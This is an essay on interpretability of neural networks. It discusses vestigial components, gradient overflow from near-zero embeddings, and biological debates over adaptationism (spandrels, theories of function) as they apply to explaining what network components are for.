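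Near-zero embeddings can do more serious harm in gated models such as Mamba, which use a running summary of the text instead of, or alongside, attention. Liu and colleagues found that when a token's embedding is almost zero, the gate that lets in information from earlier tokens is almost closed, so the stream at that position stays close to zero through many layers. RMSNorm then multiplies the gradient by up to 1,000 in each of those layers. This doesn't happen in an ordinary transformer, because its first attention layer adds information of normal size from earlier tokens.

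The resulting gradients can exceed 10³⁰. When the total length of the gradients is too large, training software usually shrinks them by dividing by that length. But if a single entry is above about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, its square is too large for FP32, so the computer records the length as infinite. Dividing by infinity turns every gradient into zero, and the model learns nothing from that batch. The near-zero embedding isn't updated either, so the same failure happens the next time its token appears.

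When Liu and colleagues trained Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, a partly gated model, on Telugu text, 62 near-zero embeddings caused this failure on about 20 per cent of steps. Limiting the embedding gradients separately prevented the failure and lowered the final test loss by about 0.03. The embeddings were left over from the model's starting weights. They had no effect on most English text but interfered with learning Telugu, which uses them.

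### What "inertia" adds

A useless part that receives no gradient stays in place because only weight decay moves it, and decay is often slow or absent. Calling this inertia usually adds nothing to the explanation. Optimisers do have something like physical inertia in their momentum term, but at the usual setting of 0.9, the influence of a past gradient falls by a factor of e in fewer than ten steps. Momentum therefore fades far too quickly to explain a part that persists for thousands of steps.

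The word could usefully describe a different situation, in which other parts have adapted to a component and now depend on it. The network might do just as well without the component after retraining, but every small step towards removing it raises the loss. Similarly, a temporary rise in the penalty kept the memorising circuit in place in the two-circuit illustration with k = 3.

Longer training can show whether a part is decaying, frozen, or still in use. Under AdamW with a constant learning rate η and weight decay λ, a part that is only decaying will shrink by a factor of e every 1/(ηλ) steps, while a part with neither gradient nor decay will not change. A part that others depend on will keep its size despite decay, and ablating it will raise the loss, although brief retraining may bring the loss back down. Such a part is a product of the network's history, but it is not strictly vestigial,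 because the current network still depends on it.

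## What leftover parts imply for explaining a component by its purpose

Researchers who find a neuron or circuit that responds to something recognisable usually explain it by its purpose, saying that the network has it because it lowers the loss. Vestigial parts and by-products are a problem for these adaptationist explanations, because vestigial parts remain after they stop lowering the loss and by-products never lowered it. Biologists had much the same argument about animals decades earlier.

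### The charge against adaptationism in biology

Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm*, attacked the habit of explaining every trait of an organism as something natural selection built for a purpose. Their title refers to St Mark's in Venice, where a dome rests on four rounded arches. Where two arches meet at right angles, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Each spandrel holds a mosaic of an evangelist above a man pouring water from a pitcher. The spandrels are a by-product of mounting a dome on four arches, and the artists made use of them, though the pictures fit so well that a visitor might think the builders made the spaces for them.

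Gould and Lewontin accepted that natural selection is the most important mechanism of evolution, but they objected to how biologists explained traits. Biologists would divide an organism into traits and propose a use for each. If a trait seemed badly suited to its use, they called it a compromise with the demands of other traits. When a proposed use failed, they looked for another, assumed one existed, or blamed their ignorance of how the animal lives. Since someone can always think of another plausible use, no observation could count against this kind of explanation.

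One of Gould and Lewontin's examples is a study of mountain bluebirds by Barash (1976). He placed a stuffed male near two nests while the resident male was away, once before the female laid her eggs and twice afterwards. The returning males were less aggressive to the dummy and to their mates after the eggs were laid. Barash inferred that males guard against rivals mainly while a rival could still father the chicks. Gould and Lewontin replied that the males might have recognised the dummy from the first visit. Barash could have tested this by showing the dummy to some males for the first time after the eggs had appeared. Another team found no such behaviour in a related species and proposed a different adaptive reason for its absence.

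They also accused biologists of confusing a part's current use with the reason it exists. *Tyrannosaurus* may have used its tiny front legs to help it get up from the ground, but that wouldn't explain why they were tiny, because its ancestors had longer ones. The legs may have shrunk as a side effect of the head and hind legs growing larger. Biologists can also be misled by what they choose to count as a trait. The human chin results from the interaction of two growth fields in the jaw, although it looks like a single part with its own purpose.

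Researchers who study neural networks can make all of these mistakes. A direction in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, like the chin, may have a clear description without being a unit the model uses. If removing a neuron does no harm, a researcher may reply that it matters on rare inputs or that other neurons compensated. Both happen, but unless the researcher names the inputs or the compensating neurons, no experiment could show that the neuron is useless.

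### Saphra's argument

In her 2023 essay for The Gradient, Saphra brings a similar charge against interpretability research. By "interpretability creationism" she means studying only the finished model and ignoring how training produced it. Her argument has roughly these steps:

1. Training leaves structures in a network that the finished network does not need, including vestiges and side effects.
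2. Some of these structures look meaningful, so it is easy to invent a purpose for them.
3. Experiments on the finished network may not expose the mistake, because they test only some behaviours, can miss interactions between parts, and put the network in states that it never met in training.
4. Earlier checkpoints provide further evidence, such as whether a structure was there before the behaviour it is supposed to explain.
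5. Researchers should therefore check their explanations against several checkpoints, not just the last one.

Saphra gives an example from her own work. She and her co-authors trained text classifiers from different random seeds, and the resulting models fell into clusters that generalised differently. The team suspected that training runs were getting trapped in different regions of the loss surface, but the runs in one cluster might just have been slower and would later have joined the other. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of either cluster became more strongly connected to it as training went on, although some other models did move to the better cluster. The team could not have ruled out the simpler explanation of slower training from the finished models alone.

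In her interview with Quanta Magazine, Saphra distinguishes between asking how a model works and asking why it works that way. A researcher might find a neuron that activates before the model outputs French, and might produce more French by raising its activation. This would not explain why the model came to work that way, which Saphra thinks researchers need to know to predict its future behaviour. Switching the neuron off might also ruin the model's French for an unexpected reason, such as the neuron's strong interactions with other parts of the model.

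Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) extend this advice to AI research as a whole in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, the position paper on training dynamics that Saphra co-wrote. They argue that a science of AI should explain why a model developed a behaviour, as well as why it gave a particular output. They would measure progress by whether researchers can predict the results of training, intervene during training, and design it to produce chosen properties. The paper objects to suppressing an unwanted behaviour without finding out how it arose. Barez and colleagues correct the common misreading that it dismisses all training after pretraining.

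Biderman and colleagues also give an example of explanation by purpose at its best. In 1862, Darwin examined an orchid whose nectar lay at the end of a spur nearly 30 centimetres long. He reasoned that something must pollinate it and predicted a moth with a proboscis long enough to reach the nectar. Biologists found the moth more than four decades later. Like Barash, Darwin assumed that a feature had a use, but he also made a prediction that could have failed.

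### What counts as a function

Whether a part is vestigial depends on what counts as its function, and philosophers of biology disagree about this. *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions* (Griffiths, 1993) compares the main theories.

Robert Cummins (1975) defines a part's function as what it contributes to some capacity of the whole system that one wants to explain. This is the part's present causal role, and finding it requires no history. The theory is so permissive that a lump of dirt stuck in a pipe has the function of a one-way valve if it happens to let water through in only one direction. Similarly, if one wants to explain the body's capacity to die of parasitic flukes, the liver has the function of housing them.

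Larry Wright, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the main alternative, on which a part's function is a selected effect, meaning something that earlier parts of the same type did and that helps to explain why the part exists now. Livers exist partly because the livers of ancestors stored glycogen and secreted bile. Livers can also house flukes, but this is not a function because it does not help to explain why livers exist. The theory also accounts for malfunction, because a diseased liver that cannot secrete bile still has that function.

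The theory of selected effects has trouble with vestiges. A blind cave fish has eyes because its ancestors' eyes could see, so on this theory their function still seems to be to see. Griffiths criticises Millikan's definition for failing to distinguish working traits from vestiges. Neander avoids the problem by counting only fairly recent selection, and Peter Godfrey-Smith defended a theory of this kind in 1994.

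Griffiths defines a trait as a vestige relative to a past function if, for a sufficiently long time, it has not helped its bearers survive and reproduce by performing that function. The time is sufficient if a useless trait would be expected to have shrunk significantly, given the mutation rate and population size. A trait is a vestige outright if this is true of all its past functions. Baring the teeth, for instance, began in some primates as preparation for an attack and came to express anger. In humans it only expresses emotion, so it is a vestige relative to attacking but still has a function.

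The second-layer heads of the small transformer that lost its in-context learning are a close parallel. They could still support in-context learning at the end of training, but by then the model used them for a different strategy. In Griffiths's terms, they were vestigial only relative to in-context learning.

In *Sex and Death*, Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) reject the view that a trait is an adaptation only for the purpose that first led to its selection. Feathers may have begun as insulation, but their later use in flight helps explain why so many animals still have them. Similarly, a later use may explain why weight decay has not removed a circuit that first formed for a different use.

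Weight decay also gives networks a version of Griffiths's time limit. In the ResNet-50 runs, an unused weight would shrink to a tenth of its size in about five epochs at the initial learning rate, so a channel would count as a vestige if it had gone about five epochs without helping the network. Fine-tuning runs are far too short for that much shrinkage, so by this standard no pretraining feature could become a vestige during fine-tuning, even if the model never used it again. Without weight decay, an unused component would never become a vestige.

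The strict definition of a vestigial component has no such waiting period. This suits neural networks better, because researchers can measure a component's present usefulness directly instead of inferring it from shrinkage. A waiting period does keep functions from coming and going with temporary changes in the environment. A feature for Welsh text should not become vestigial just because a few hundred batches contain no Welsh. Measuring the loss on the whole training mixture, rather than on recent batches, avoids this problem without a waiting period.

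### Three verdicts on one neuron

A channel in one of ResNet-50's middle modules might respond most strongly to Labradors. This preference might have lowered the loss in the first epoch but been useless since epoch 5, while the channel's response to fur in general still helps the network to recognise many animals. The theories differ on whether the Labrador preference has a purpose at epoch 90.

| Theory of function | Function of the preference | Is it vestigial? |
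|---|---|---|
| Selected effects, however old | Signalling Labradors | No, it still has its original function |
| Recent selection | None | Yes, although the channel as a whole is not |
| Present causal role in accuracy | None | The theory has no concept of a vestige |

Under the causal-role theory, whether the preference has a function depends on what one is trying to explain. If the network often mistakes golden retrievers for Labradors, the preference may have a function in producing that error. Under either selection theory, the answer depends on the preference's early history, so if it came from the channel's random starting weights and never lowered the loss, it has no function and cannot be a vestige.

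The evidence does not settle which verdict is right for the real neurons in the middle modules. Removing the most selective channels from a fully trained network still reduced accuracy, so at least some of them have a current causal role. The experiment did not identify that role, and it may be unrelated to class selectivity. Ranadive and colleagues found that selective neurons in the last module mattered throughout training, so signalling classes can count as their function under all three theories.

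A decline in selectivity is not enough to show that selectivity lost its function. Neander's definition of function requires that an effect made a trait more common, but Griffiths objects that a trait can have a function while it is becoming rarer. Where aggressive animals are spreading, for example, peaceful ones may persist in smaller numbers because they avoid injury, and this function explains why any are left. Similarly, average selectivity in the middle modules fell after the first epochs and then levelled off, and some continuing use might explain why it fell no further.

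Selected effects are also harder to establish than early usefulness. Removing a channel at epoch 1 could show that its class signal helped the network then, but not that gradient descent strengthened the signal for that reason. A more direct method is to trace which part of the gradient built a feature, as Rofin and colleagues did for squares on an Othello board. They say most earlier work on features takes a "teleological perspective", explaining a feature by its role in the finished model rather than by how it arose.

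### How gradient descent differs from natural selection

Theories based on selection apply to networks only if training is enough like selection. Griffiths extends his theory to human artefacts, including tools that people improved by trial and error. If one shape of tool works better because it is well balanced, people may copy it for generations without knowing why. The shape then has the function of balancing the tool, although nobody intended it. A neuron is similar, since engineers choose the loss and the architecture but do not plan what each neuron will do.

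Training has no generations of copies, however. Arthur (2026) argues in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* that selection can occur without them. He says a system undergoes cumulative selection if its features vary at random, some of its states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as the ones just before it. He thinks gradient descent meets these conditions. Random batches of data make the weights vary, the weights change less as the network approaches a good solution, and a small learning rate keeps successive states similar.

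Arthur considers the objection that the gradient biases the variation, and answers that selective breeding is also biased. The comparison is not very close. A breeder chooses which puppies to breed from a group that already differ by chance. Gradient descent calculates a change to a single network instead of trying out variants.

A combination lock example from Arthur's paper, adapted from Richard Dawkins, shows how much feedback can speed up a search. The lock has 23 wheels with 26 letters each, and the aim is to spell a particular phrase. Guessing all the letters at random once a second would take about 10²⁵ years. If each correct letter stays fixed once found, the search takes about ten minutes, even when the letters have to be found in order. If a signal also indicates which way to turn each wheel, and all the wheels move one letter per second, the phrase appears within 13 seconds, because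 no letter is more than 13 places away. Gradient descent is like the last case, except that the signal gives only the local slope and may lead to a poor solution.

Arthur's account has a further problem when applied to networks. He defines an adaptation as a value, or set of values, that makes a state last longer. A dead ReLU neuron gets no gradient, so without weight decay its weights may never change again. By this definition, being dead is an adaptation, even though it does nothing to reduce the loss. The account may still help explain why dead neurons accumulate, since live neurons keep changing until some happen to reach a state in which they stop. But dead neurons also show that a part can persist in a network without being useful.

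Two papers from 2025 describe other differences. According to *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, gradient descent selects from the patterns in the random starting weights and cannot generate new variation on top of what it has built. A gradient in a new direction affects the whole network and can disrupt what it has already learned. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* adds that developing brains produce too many connections and prune the weaker ones, which lets them learn without a signal as informative as a gradient.

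In one respect, these differences favour adaptationist explanations of networks. Natural selection acts on whole animals, so a slightly harmful gene can spread because it sits near a useful one. Gradient descent computes a separate slope for every weight, so it can correct a harmful weight even when the rest of the network works well. Transformers still have something like genetic linkage where they use the same weights at every position, and many by-products arise this way.

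Other differences between evolution and training make leftovers more likely in networks. Useless organs shrink partly because animals that spend no resources on them may outbreed those that do. A network does not compete with others that lack its useless parts. Only weight decay works against such parts, and it penalises large weights rather than wasted computation. Accidents of the starting weights also matter more in a single network than in a large population. The best way to identify such accidents is to train several networks from different random seeds, as Saphra recommends in her interview with Quanta Magazine.

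### How far the argument against adaptationism goes

One reply to Saphra is that researchers can establish what a part does now without knowing its history. She partly agrees, accepting in The Gradient that analysis of a finished model can show that a neuron activates when some property is present, or that some information is accessible. She adds that causal claims require interventions, and that observations of training may also need experimental confirmation.

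Saphra's opening example supports this reply more than she suggests. For centuries, Europeans believed that a small bird considered it an honour to raise a cuckoo's chick. Saphra argues that it took evolutionary thinking to see that the bird was being tricked. But comparing nests with and without a cuckoo would have shown that the host loses its own chicks, without any knowledge of ancestry. Evolution is needed to explain why a bird would feed a chick that harms it.

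If a later component in a network cancels the effect of an attention head, a researcher can discover this in the finished network by removing both. Earlier checkpoints might suggest which pair to test, but the researcher needs them only to find out whether the head was once useful and the later component developed to cancel it.

For practical purposes, it is often enough to know what a component now causes a model to do. Someone who wants to steer a model away from a behaviour needs a component that controls that behaviour, however the component arose. Biderman and colleagues accept that this kind of engineering works, but argue that without a theory of training, one cannot tell when a fix will fail or whether it will work at a larger scale.

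Another reply is that, under weight decay, every component that still has non-zero weights near equilibrium should help lower the training loss. A researcher may then reasonably assume that a part has some use even if the first proposed use is wrong, an assumption that Gould and Lewontin criticised in biology. But this argument does not establish what the use is or whether it helps on unseen data. It also applies only near equilibrium, which fine-tuning hardly ever reaches.

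A third reply is that a few vestiges do not show that vestiges are common. Gould and Lewontin make a similar point when they write that "in natural history, all possible things happen sometimes". The frequency of vestiges affects how often a test will mislead. Suppose that a test of finished networks accepts 90 per cent of useful components as useful, and wrongly accepts 30 per cent of vestigial ones. If 2 per cent of all components are vestigial, fewer than 1 in 100 of the accepted components will be. If 40 per cent are vestigial, almost 1 in 5 will be. These numbers are invented, and the experiments on selectivity, grokking and attention heads were not designed to estimate the real ones. Saphra's argument shows that checking earlier checkpoints can be worthwhile, but it is still unknown how much error this would prevent.

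The claim that a part is vestigial can also be untested. Ranadive and colleagues write in their abstract that their results suggest that selective neurons are vestigial, and in their introduction that the results demonstrate this. Biderman and colleagues later cite the paper as having shown this, without citing any further experiment. In Quanta Magazine, Saphra says more cautiously that selectivity might be vestigial, but she also says that preventing it improves performance. In the experiments described earlier, a mild penalty on selectivity improved performance in one network, but strong penalties did not.

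Someone who believes a component is vestigial could fit any ablation result to that belief. They could take a harmless removal as confirmation, and explain a harmful one by saying that other parts had come to depend on a leftover. Someone who believes every component has a purpose could likewise explain any harmless ablation by saying that the component matters only on rare inputs or that other parts compensate for its loss. Either kind of explanation may be correct in a particular case, but it needs its own test.

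### Evidence for calling a part useful or vestigial

*Adaptation*, a Cambridge Companion chapter, quotes George Williams's 1966 description of adaptation as "a special and onerous concept". Williams wanted biologists to call an effect a function only when it was clearly the product of design rather than chance. Calling a part "vestigial" should be harder still to justify, because it implies that the part had a function and lost it. The table gives a reasonable standard for each of four claims about a component, including what would count against it.

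| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| It is in use | Removing it raises the loss more than removing random components of the same size | No rise, even on the inputs that activate it most and with likely substitutes removed too |
| It is used for X | Removing it harms X, as predicted beforehand, and harms unrelated abilities much less | Similar harm to everything |
| It is there because of X | Its effect on X led training to build or maintain it | It forms just as readily when X does not affect the training loss |
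| It is vestigial | Removing it raised the training loss at an earlier checkpoint but does not now | Harm on some training inputs now, or no harm at any earlier checkpoint |

Evidence that a component is in use should also rule out the possibility that it and another part cancel each other. Briefly retraining the network without the component can reveal such a dependence, but the researcher should check which weights changed, because other parts may have learned the component's function.

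Showing that a component is now useless requires a test that could have detected a use. Overall accuracy, for example, can hide the effect of a channel that serves a single class. Researchers who call a component vestigial should therefore state the largest effect their test might have missed. They should also specify which function the component has lost, because a channel can stop signalling Labradors but still detect fur.

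Many components will not meet either standard, often because nobody saved the earlier checkpoints. If removing such a component has no measurable effect, "no known function" describes it more accurately than "vestigial".
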